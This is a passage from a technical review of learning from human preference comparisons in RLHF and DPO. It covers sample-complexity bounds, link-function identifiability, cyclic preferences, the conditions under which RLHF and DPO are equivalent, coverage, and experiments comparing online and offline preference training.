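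For a small environment with S states and A actions, in which annotators compare single steps, the paper works out both bills:

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\right)\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons}$$

Learning from comparisons takes as many episodes as the underlying algorithm needs with true rewards. However, the bound on comparisons is larger than the bound on episodes by a factor of SA/(Hα²), so it can still require a great deal of extra labelling.

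Much of the need for labels comes from the factor 1/α². For the logistic curve, this factor is about 26 if reward gaps never exceed 1, about 22,600 if they reach 5, and about 485 million if they reach 10. Its size is partly an artefact of the proof, which uses the same sampling error for every win frequency, even though frequencies near 100% vary much less. The Fisher information calculated earlier implies that measuring a gap at the edge of the range takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/α. That factor is far smaller, about 22,000 at a gap of 10, but it still grows exponentially with the gap.

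The bound on comparisons is independent of the amount of practice only if the algorithm tolerates reward errors well. Many standard algorithms do. For the rest, the paper gives a conversion that makes any algorithm tolerate errors of 1/C(ε, δ), but with that tolerance the bound grows with the square of C and so depends on the amount of practice.

A second algorithm in the paper, P-OMLE, skips the inversion and fits the rewards to the labels by maximum likelihood. In one family of problems, this reduces the dependence on d from cubic to linear, but the factor 1/α² remains. Asking annotators to rank K trajectories at once could also reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to about K. According to the paper, this reduction is doubtful with human annotators, because the proof has one person rank many copies of the same two items and treats the results as independent.

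### Two cases in which comparisons are not enough

The theorem requires the learner to know the link function, which must have a minimum slope. Two lemmas show why, using a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

Suppose there are three outcomes. Annotators prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80%, and the first to the third 90.3%. The logistic curve with one set of rewards and a curve made of straight pieces with another set fit these figures equally well. The agent can choose either the second outcome for certain or a gamble with a 61% chance of the first and a 39% chance of the third.

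| Link function | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Average reward of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | certain outcome |
| Straight pieces | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | gamble |

A learner that knows all three percentages perfectly still can't tell which choice is better unless it knows the curve. (The paper prints the chances of the gamble the other way round, which makes the certain outcome better under both curves. The lemma holds once they are swapped.)

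The other lemma concerns annotators who never make mistakes, so the better outcome wins every comparison and the link function is a step, flat on either side. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 would produce the same comparison results as rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. But a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and worst outcomes averages −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, while the middle outcome is worth 0 under both.

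If the agent only had to pick one outcome from a list, a ranking of the outcomes would be enough and neither lemma would matter. Generating text involves no randomness from outside the language model, but the sizes of the differences in reward still matter when the model has to trade performance on one prompt against performance on another, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. They also matter under the KL penalty, where the optimal policy's probability for each response depends on the exponential of that response's reward.

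### Improving a policy without knowing the link function

Zhang and Ying (2025) prove in *Sign-SZPO* that a learner can make progress without knowing the link function, which seems to contradict the first lemma. Their algorithm shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction. The old and new policies each produce N batches of D trajectories, and annotators choose the better batch in each of the N pairs. If the majority favours the new policy, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite direction. It uses only the winner of the vote, so it doesn't need to convert a percentage into a reward. The link function must still be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero.

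The lemma assumes an annotator who compares two individual outcomes, whereas the annotator in *Sign-SZPO* compares the average rewards of two batches, and the link function applies to the difference between those averages. Given a large enough batch of gambles, the second annotator would slightly favour the gamble in the example above if its average reward is 0.005, and the certain outcome if the average is −0.024. This annotator does the averaging that the learner could not do without knowing the scale of the rewards.

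The difficulty returns when each batch contains only one trajectory. Zhang and Ying compare a policy that always earns 1 with a rival that earns 2 with probability ε and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. The rival is always better on average, earning 1 + ε. But an annotator who reliably picks the higher reward prefers it only about 20% of the time when ε is close to zero, and more than half the time only once ε exceeds 0.375. With a logistic link function, the threshold is 0.277. The convergence theorem therefore includes an error floor, which depends on the smallest difference between policies that annotators can detect. This difference is at most of the order of H/√D, but Zhang and Ying concede that people may be unable to judge the average of a large batch.

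The guarantee is also weaker than the one for P2R. It ensures a policy that small parameter changes can no longer improve much, but that policy may be far from the best. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is of little use for models with billions of them.

The policies in the main experiments had about 6,000 parameters and controlled simulated robots. Zhang and Ying compared their algorithm, Sign-SZPO, with ZPG, a similar method that assumes a logistic link. When the simulated annotators switched from a logistic link to a linear one, the final score on a running task fell from 1,734 to 1,346 for ZPG but only from 1,589 to 1,542 for Sign-SZPO. These experiments used single trajectories, which caused little trouble, probably because the robots' movements were nearly deterministic.

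### When no reward fits the preferences

People's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 60%. No reward function with an increasing link function can produce these majorities, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. "The policy with the highest reward" is then undefined, so the learner needs another goal.

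*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* adopts the von Neumann winner, an idea from voting theory. It is a policy, possibly a random one, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every other policy. In the example, it writes A and B one time in six each and C two times in three. Against a rival that always writes A, it loses more often than it wins when it writes B, but it writes C often enough to make up for this exactly. The same happens against rivals that always write B or always write C. The von Neumann winner is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, and such an equilibrium always exists.

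When annotators judge only how an episode ends, the paper's method finds this policy by running two learners against each other. Each acts in its own copy of the environment, and an annotator compares the two final states. The learner whose final state is preferred gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each learner's rewards change as its opponent improves, so both must use algorithms designed for changing rewards. For a small environment, about H³S²A/ε² episodes are enough, with one comparison per episode, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

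This bound contains no α because the goal is a win rate, which the labels measure directly, so there is no need to invert the link function where it is flat. The drawback is that the von Neumann winner may not be the policy with the highest reward. They are the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the environment is deterministic, but they can differ when outcomes are random. In Zhang and Ying's example, annotators usually prefer the policy that earns less on average.

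### A better opponent for each comparison

A learner meant to maximise reward can still use win rates. Before anyone had shown this, researchers disagreed about whether the exponential dependence on the reward range was avoidable. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* conjectured in 2023 that a local measure of slope could replace the smallest slope over the whole range. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, an online version of DPO with a bonus that steers the policy away from responses typical of the reference policy. Its guarantee still grew exponentially with the reward range, and Chen and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues conjectured this might be unavoidable.

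Chen and colleagues refuted that conjecture with an algorithm called SE-POPO. P2R compares new trajectories with a fixed one from a random policy, and XPO compares them with samples from the reference policy. Both opponents are weak, so as training succeeds, the new responses win almost every comparison and the labels stop distinguishing good responses from excellent ones, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 5 and 10. With a stronger opponent, the labels can distinguish them again.

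A lemma makes this precise. Let y be the current response, y* the best one and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most one point better than y′, then

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big]$$

where R_max is the reward range. Against a good enough opponent, a small shortfall in win rate therefore guarantees a fairly small shortfall in reward, with no exponential factor.

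The learner has no good opponent at the start, so SE-POPO builds one in stages. In each stage, the opponent stays fixed while the learner trains on fresh comparisons, using a DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate against that opponent. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent. Even a poor opponent is useful, because if the best response beats it nearly always, a learner that gets close to the same win rate must win well over half its comparisons. A response that wins 80% of the time is 1.4 points higher in reward. Each stage raises the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough.

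The full guarantee requires on the order of d R_max⁷/ε² comparisons, again up to logarithms, where d is now the number of features that determine the preferences. The table compares how this bound and the two exponential factors from P2R grow with the reward range, leaving out all other factors.

| Reward range | 1/α | 1/α² (P2R bound) | Range to the seventh power (SE-POPO bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
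| 1 | 5 | 26 | 1 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 10 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 billion |
| 30 | 1 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The new bound grows as the seventh power of the range, so it beats 1/α only for ranges above about 21. The refutation matters mainly because it shows that learning from comparisons doesn't have to get exponentially harder as the range grows. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes. The proof also needs a very small KL penalty and a best policy that isn't too far from the reference policy.

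They tested the choice of opponent separately, using ordinary iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a preference model as the annotator. In one version, both responses came from the latest policy. In the other, one response came from the latest policy and one from the initial model. After three rounds, the two versions beat the initial model about equally often, 91.2% and 89.4% of the time. But the distribution of rewards changed little between the second and third rounds when the initial model was the opponent, while it kept improving when both responses came from the latest policy. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was only slightly higher than the alternatives, at 73.3% compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO.

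### An exponential cost that true rewards share

The algorithms so far mostly rely on deliberate exploration, which is hard to implement faithfully with a large network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simpler method can work. In each round the learner fits a reward function to all its comparisons, uses the closed form to compute the best policy for that reward, and samples a response from it with no bonus for uncertainty. It then compares that response with one from the reference policy. Total regret, the policy's shortfall from the best policy summed over all rounds, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Without a KL penalty, regret in general has to grow with the square root of that number.

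The KL penalty ensures exploration. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. Every response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a nonzero probability, and the learner keeps getting evidence about all of them. A similar argument works for preferences that no reward can represent, with the equilibrium of a game replacing the optimal policy.

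But the regret bound also contains a factor exponential in 1/β, because a response may become rarer by that factor than it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000. Xie and colleagues show that learners without deliberate exploration can actually be delayed exponentially. In their example with only two responses, online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The reference policy almost never produces the better response, so annotators rarely get to compare it with the other one.

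This exponential factor looks like the one from the logistic curve but has a different cause. With rewards between 0 and 1, the curve's slope never falls below 0.197, so large gaps can't be responsible. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, make the comparison directly by analysing greedy learners that see either numerical rewards or Bradley–Terry comparisons. Writing η for 1/β, T for the number of rounds and |R| for the number of candidate reward functions, the regret with either kind of feedback is at most of the order of

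$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|R|\,T}{\delta}$$

In the proof for numerical rewards, the exponential comes from a step that doesn't depend on the form of the labels. The learner's error is small on responses generated by its past policies, but it has to be small on responses the next policy will generate. The probabilities that any two of these policies give a response can differ by a factor of up to e^(2η), so the error bound can grow by the same factor.

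Adding a bonus for uncertain responses removes the exponential factor from both bounds. Regret is then at most proportional to ηd, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension for the kind of feedback in use. The greedy bound is smaller when the KL penalty is strong and d is large, while the bound with the bonus is smaller when the penalty is weak. Wang and colleagues found the same crossover in a small simulation with numerical rewards, three contexts and three actions. Since the exponential factor appears in the greedy bounds for both kinds of feedback, it can't be attributed to the use of comparisons. However, equal upper bounds don't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally hard to learn from, because either bound may be loose.

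### What the proofs require of annotators

The proofs give no reason to think that learning from comparisons is inherently much worse than learning from true rewards, provided that annotators follow the assumed model and keep answering new questions. Those conditions are demanding. P2R has annotators compare the same two trajectories m times and treats the answers as independent. With a tolerance of 0.1 and reward gaps of up to 5, its formula gives more than two million comparisons for one pair, even without the factor of d and the constants. Real annotators would also share misunderstandings and blind spots, which repeating the question does not average out. If they consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the algorithm will learn a reward that ranks the wrong answer higher.

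The proofs for reward-based preferences also assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that the learner can search through them all. P2R has to find the two surviving reward functions that disagree most about a new trajectory, which is impractical for large networks. *AERO* does something similar with a few networks, sending a pair to the original source when its ensemble of reward models disagrees. A few networks can all agree and still be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

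Standard RLHF departs from these conditions in a more basic way. It has no equivalent of the fourth step of P2R, so no annotator sees a new response, however much the plausible reward functions disagree about it.

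## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons: when the routes agree and when they part

When no new labels can be collected, RLHF and DPO use the same evidence about the true reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two methods also produce the same policies. These assumptions often fail in practice, and which method does better depends on which one fails.

### Why both routes can reach the same policy

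The proof is easiest without a reference policy, so we set β to 1 and replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, H(π), the average of −log π over the policy's own responses. Any policy can then serve as a reward model that scores each response by its log-probability. Fitting the comparisons directly means finding the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities best explain the labels under the Bradley–Terry model.

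Now suppose that the reward models available to RLHF are exactly these log-probability functions. Fitting a reward model is then the same minimisation over the same functions, so the result is r̂ = log π̂. The reinforcement learning stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\hat\pi-\log\pi]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π̂. The best policy is therefore π̂, which direct fitting had already found.

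The argument with a reference policy is similar. The reward implied by a DPO policy is β log(π_DPO/π_ref). If the reward model r̂ equals this, up to a constant c(x) for each prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})+\mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$$

and the best policy is the DPO policy. Swamy and colleagues build their reward class from log-probabilities alone, so they need an extra assumption: the policy class must contain the policy that fits the data best out of all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Shi and colleagues build the reward class from the ratio π/π_ref instead and don't need this assumption.

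The main assumption in both versions is that reward models and policies can express the same functions. Developers usually build both from the same kind of network, which makes this seem plausible. But a policy scores a response token by token, with probabilities that sum to one at every step, while a reward model outputs one number for the finished text. The two networks can also differ in size. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

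The theorems also assume exact optimization, meaning that every stage of training reaches the best possible value of its objective. Any update rule that does this gives the same result. The proof holds for any number and quality of comparisons, even when annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because both routes fit the same curve to the same labels and make the same errors.

Several policies can fit the comparisons equally well, and Swamy and colleagues restate their theorems to allow for this in the later version of their paper. Under the restated theorems, RLHF and DPO have the same set of possible results, but two training runs may still end at different policies in that set. In the earlier four-response example, one policy with the lowest possible DPO loss wrote C 90% of the time. RLHF can also return that policy if the reward model scores C 3.9 points above A, and comparisons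 of A with B don't rule out such a score.

Swamy and colleagues also describe a case in which a model's own samples make no difference on average. SPIN trains a model to prefer human-written demonstrations to its own responses. With a linear link function, its update is the ordinary imitation update plus a term proportional to the average of ∇log π over the model's responses. That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability of all responses, which is always one.

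### When a model class cannot represent the truth

Shi and colleagues study what happens when the classes of reward models and policies differ. They give both methods unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, so any remaining error comes from what the networks can't represent. There are four cases, depending on whether the reward class contains the true reward r* and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy π*.

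One of their constructions can illustrate all of them. A prompt has three possible responses. E and F each have a true reward of 12, and G has a reward of 0. The reference policy writes each response a third of the time, and β is 1. The ideal policy writes E and F half the time each and almost never writes G. This raises the objective J, the average true reward minus the KL penalty, from the reference policy's 8 to 11.59.

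A narrow policy class has only one adjustable number, x, which lies between −4 and 4:

$$\pi(E)\propto e^{x/2},\qquad \pi(F)\propto e^{-x/2},\qquad \pi(G)\propto 1$$

A higher x makes E more likely and F less likely, and the probability of G always lies between theirs, so no value of x favours both E and F over G. A narrow reward class has the same defect if it forces the score of G to be the average of the scores of E and F. The table gives the value of J that each method reaches.

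| Which class is narrow | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Policy class only | 9.93 | 8 |
| Reward class only | 8 | 11.59 |
| Both, in the same way | 8 | 8 |

When only the policy class is narrow, RLHF learns the rewards exactly and then looks for the best policy in that class. That policy has x at 4 or, equally well, −4. It produces E 87% of the time, G 12% and F 2%, which makes F rare to keep G less likely.

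DPO has to fit three kinds of comparison with one number, x. The wins of E over G push x up, the wins of F over G push it down equally hard, and the even results between E and F pull it towards zero. The loss is lowest at x = 0, where the policy writes G a third of the time even though G loses almost every comparison. Raising the reward of E and F from 12 to 1,000 wouldn't change this. DPO minimises its misfit to the comparisons, while RLHF maximises reward. These goals agree when some policy in the class can fit every comparison, but no policy in this class can.

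When only the reward class is narrow, the same conflict arises in fitting the reward model. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO's policy class is unrestricted, so it fits all the comparisons and reaches the optimum. When the reward and policy classes are narrow in the same way, the equivalence theorem applies again, and both methods return the reference policy.

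If neither class can represent the truth and one contains the other, either method can produce the better policy. RLHF can do so even when its reward model ranks responses incorrectly. In one example by Shi and colleagues, E and F have a true reward of 1 and β is 0.1. The only reward function available to RLHF scores E at 0.1, G at 0 and F at −0.1, so it wrongly ranks F below G. RLHF still reaches a J of 0.729, against 0.667 for DPO, because the wrong reward shifts the policy towards E and away from an even split among the three responses.

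### Fresh labels for a policy that cannot fit them

In the narrow-policy case, DPO may do no better even with fresh labels. Shi and colleagues analyse online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs and gets true comparisons for them. They use a sampling method called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy. For the others, it draws one response from a version of the policy shifted away from the reference policy and one from a version shifted towards it. The pairs are chosen to make the gradient of the DPO loss match the gradient of J.

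They prove that the match is close when the policy's implied rewards are already nearly right. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every implied gap is within 0.1 of the true gap, each pair's contribution is off by at most about 5%. If the rewards range up to 10, the same formula allows an error more than 200 times the contribution itself, so the guarantee is useless. The cause is again the flat part of the logistic curve.

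In the example with E, F and G, the narrow policy can't represent nearly correct implied rewards, and online DPO with PILAF returns to x = 0. If training reached x = 2, where the policy writes E 67% of the time, the even results between E and F would pull x back about twice as hard as E's wins over G would push it up. More true comparisons can't help, because DPO already had an unlimited number.

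Fresh samples do help in a variant where the true rewards are 24 for E, 12 for F and 0 for G, and both classes are narrow. With fixed comparisons, RLHF and DPO both settle at an x of about 1.5 and a J of 15.6. Online DPO, with both responses drawn from the current policy, moves to x = 4 and a J of 20.3. As the policy writes F less often, fewer comparisons are between F and G, the pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order. The unlimited fixed data already contained the result of every such comparison, so the gain came from giving more weight to responses that the policy now writes. In principle, a learner could have achieved the same gain by reweighting the old data.

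### How often each case arises

Shi and colleagues expect the policy class to fall short more often than a reward class of the same size. The optimal policy's probability for each token depends on the rewards of every possible continuation, whereas a reward model only has to score finished text. They also show that, when the reward depends on few features, DPO can need many more comparisons than reward learning, even if both classes contain the truth. The reward class is more likely to fall short when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT.

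They tested the cases with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters, using another GPT-2 model as the gold reward. They narrowed the policy class by freezing the first half of the network, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was narrow, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were narrow, RLHF did worse, probably because its reward model was too weak.

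These experiments don't isolate the effect of the model classes. The DPO runs were online and used the gold reward to label new responses, so part of DPO's advantage over RLHF with the narrow reward model may come from its fresh labels. The strong reward model was the gold reward itself, so RLHF with that model trained on the true reward.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study limited data. They assume that rewards are linear in d_R features and that the logarithms of policy probabilities are linear in d_P features. Leaving out a bias that both methods get from the KL penalty, and factors for coverage, the errors with n comparisons are of the order of

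$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

If β shrinks in proportion to √(d_P/n), the DPO error becomes √(d_P/n), and which method has the smaller error depends on whether the policy class or the reward class has more features. A policy class with four times as many features as the reward class would need about four times as many comparisons for the same error.

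When the true reward isn't linear, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO also has an additional error, equal to β times the KL divergence between the best policy in its class and the optimal policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that lowering β as the data grow can make DPO's additional error vanish. This seems to require a policy class that comes close to the optimal policy. The error is exactly the difference in J between the optimal policy and the best policy in the class, and if the class is narrow, that difference can stay large at any β.

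### Responses that the comparisons leave out

Unlimited comparisons from the reference policy eventually include every response that the policy can write. A real dataset doesn't, and many policies then fit it equally well. *The Importance of Online Data* analyses this problem using coverage. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π,

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

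The reference policy is in the denominator because the analysis assumes that it generated the compared responses. "Every policy" includes one that always generates the reference policy's least likely response, so C_glo is at least the number of possible responses. For responses of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is more than 10²³⁴.

Local coverage places the same limit only on policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε. Its constant, C_ε, is never larger than C_glo and may be far smaller, but it can still be enormous. With a KL divergence of 5, a policy can produce a certain response 10% of the time even if the reference policy produces it e⁵⁰ times less often.

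*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO needs global coverage. In the counterexample, the reference policy splits all its probability between two responses and gives a third none. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that DPO has learned a policy whose implied rewards for those two responses are each 0.1 too low. The closed form then gives each of them e⁻¹, or 37%, of its optimal probability. Their optimal probabilities sum to one, so the remaining 63% goes to the third response. Because the reference policy gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

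As in the four-response example, comparisons alone would let a DPO policy put any amount of probability on the missing response. In the counterexample, the policy fails even though the proof assumes that the learner has also measured the absolute rewards to within a small error.

The example is less realistic in two ways. First, a language model gives every response some probability, so the KL divergence is finite. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, it would add about 29 to the KL divergence, or 2.9 points to the penalty. Second, the theorem shows only that a bad policy fits the data, and gradient descent starting from the reference policy may not find it.

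Moving probability to an unseen response can also be right. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three responses that the reference policy writes equally often, where the second response's features lie halfway between those of the first and third. Suppose annotators compare only the first two and prefer the second by one point of reward. With β at 1, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. This lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the preferred one, and doubles that of the third. If the true reward is linear in the same features, the third response is the best.

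### Why sampling controls the KL divergence without labels

RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on its own objective as the reference policy, which pays no KL penalty and has an average score of at least −R′. The RLHF policy's average score is at most R′, so the penalty β KL can't exceed 2R′, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

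The policy therefore stays in the region where local coverage applies. If the learned reward has squared error ε_r on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall in J is at most on the order of C_ε√ε_r, where ε = 2R′/β. The corresponding bound for DPO is C_glo√ε_r.

In the counterexample, the RLHF policy never produces the third response, because the closed form multiplies that response's reference probability, which is zero, by a finite number. If the reference probability were 10⁻²⁰ instead, with R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy would produce the response at most five times in a trillion.

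This is consistent with the equivalence theorems, which require the reward models and policies to express the same functions. Limiting the reward model's scores breaks that condition, because the DPO policy's implied reward has no such limit. *The Importance of Online Data* acknowledges that without the limit RLHF fails in the same way as DPO, since a reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high score. A limit is realistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards during training.

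Unlabeled samples from the current policy provide no new evidence about the true reward, but they can be used to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the policy has moved. The estimate requires only the probabilities that the two networks assign to each sample. The DPO loss, by contrast, measures movement only on responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to other responses without increasing the loss.

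*The Importance of Online Data* uses this to design a hybrid method called HyPO. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, samples unlabelled responses from the current policy, estimates the KL divergence from them, and updates the policy to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. HyPO has to generate text during training, unlike DPO, but it needs no reward model. The researchers compared the two methods on summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 judging the win rate.

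| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did when training made five passes through the data. In a second experiment, both methods trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

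HyPO's win rate on the summaries was still lower than published win rates for PPO with a reward model. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that poor control of the KL divergence explains only part of DPO's disadvantage. They add that some successful offline methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### Errors that only new labels can correct

Training on the true reward corrects wrong guesses about responses missing from the data, but it doesn't remove every problem described here. In the example with E, F and G, RLHF with the narrow policy class had a perfect reward model, which amounts to having the true reward, and still reached only 9.93 out of a possible 11.59.

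In the four-response example, annotators compared only A and B. Suppose the reward model extrapolates badly and gives D, the worst response, a score of 4, with A at 0.5, B at −0.5 and C at 0. RLHF then returns a policy that writes D 84% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.60 before training to −0.70. The policy produces D thousands of times during training, and the reward model gives it a 4 each time. The KL penalty limits how common D becomes, but it depends only on probabilities and can't show that D is bad.

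If the same policy continued training on the true reward, D would score −1 the next time the policy wrote it, and training would then make D rare. Fresh comparisons would also correct the error, because D loses to A 88% of the time.

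## Experiments that gave online and offline training the same comparisons

Under idealised assumptions RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, but when those assumptions fail either one can produce the better policy. In 2024 Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave both methods the same comparisons and measured which produced the better policy. Their models were small, with 770 million parameters in the main runs and 11 billion in the largest, so the numbers are dated. The design remains more useful, because they also tested five possible explanations for the gap between the two methods, one at a time.

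### A gold judge and one loss for both routes

People can't label every response that a policy writes during an experiment, so Tang and colleagues trained models to judge responses instead. They used four public datasets of human comparisons, which covered summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies and chats from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained a model with 11 billion parameters to predict the human choices, then used it to relabel every pair. They treated the judgements of this gold preference model as the truth and could use it to judge any response.

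The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, a proxy preference model with 770 million parameters first learned from the same pairs. At every step the policy then wrote two responses to each of 32 prompts, the proxy chose the winners, and the policy trained on the result. Both routes used IPO, a relative of DPO that minimises

$$\left(\beta h-\tfrac12\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

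The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as h grows, whereas this loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 for the β of 0.1 used in the online runs.

All policies started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate both the winning and losing responses in the four datasets, so its early samples resembled those responses. The online runs used a single configuration, partly taken from earlier work that had tuned it on summaries. The researchers pooled offline results from several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, and this wider search favoured offline training.

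The experiments compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Both kinds of training eventually make a policy worse, so a comparison after a fixed number of steps might measure one method before its peak and the other after it. The gold model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of one fixed opponent, and the policy's score was its win rate. That opponent had been trained online with the gold model choosing the winners, so it got true verdicts on the responses it was writing, while the other policies had only the labels on the fixed pairs or the proxy's predictions.

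Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpful replies. These runs isolate the effect of sampling under a learned reward. They don't measure how much more fresh gold labels would add, because the gold-trained opponent was a single fixed policy and wasn't tested across a range of divergences.

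### The same pairs in a different order

The first hypothesis, coverage, was that an online run sees more varied responses than the fixed dataset contains. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model, data and updates are the same. The researchers confirmed this, but found that losing even one or two batches could make the two runs diverge widely.

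Then they shuffled the pairs. On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training. Chat Arena was a partial exception, where training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result.

Shuffling keeps every response and label, so the collection holds as much information about the gold model as before, but the pairs no longer match the policy. In the original order, the policy always trains on responses that it is currently likely to write. After shuffling, a pair from the end of the run may come up at step 100, when the policy would almost never write either response. Learning to rank those two does little to improve the responses it does write. The order also affects the weighting. Online training ends on pairs from the late policy, and the earlier example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 showed that such a shift can help even when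 the old data already contain every comparison.

The match need not be exact, since light shuffling left the results unchanged and they fell only once the pairs had moved far enough from their original positions. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests a related cause, which is that offline losses regularise the policy badly when all the responses come from a source other than the policy. Its remedy is importance sampling, which reweights stored responses by how likely the current policy is to write them.

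### Better responses in the fixed data

Tang and colleagues tested a second hypothesis, that the offline policies did worse because the original responses were mediocre. They had the final online policy write both responses to every prompt and the gold model label the new pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and the resulting policy was far worse than the one that had written the responses.

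This failure is striking because the labels were new and came from the gold model. The learner received true information about good responses but could make little use of it because those responses were very different from anything it would write itself. The theory behind IPO predicts a better outcome, but only when the data cover every response.

Results from other datasets supported the same conclusion. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from a partly trained online policy worked better than pairs from two later stages of the online run. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help by itself. It was hard to improve on the original pairs, which resembled the starting model's own samples.

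### Why better classifiers were not better writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO is also a classifier, predicting that the response with the larger log(π/π_ref) is better. The third hypothesis was that the proxy classifies more accurately than an offline policy, and that this explains the online advantage. The results supported the first part, with the proxies reaching 70–90% accuracy in training while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The comparison was not quite even, because the proxy took both responses as input together, while a policy has to assign each one a probability separately.

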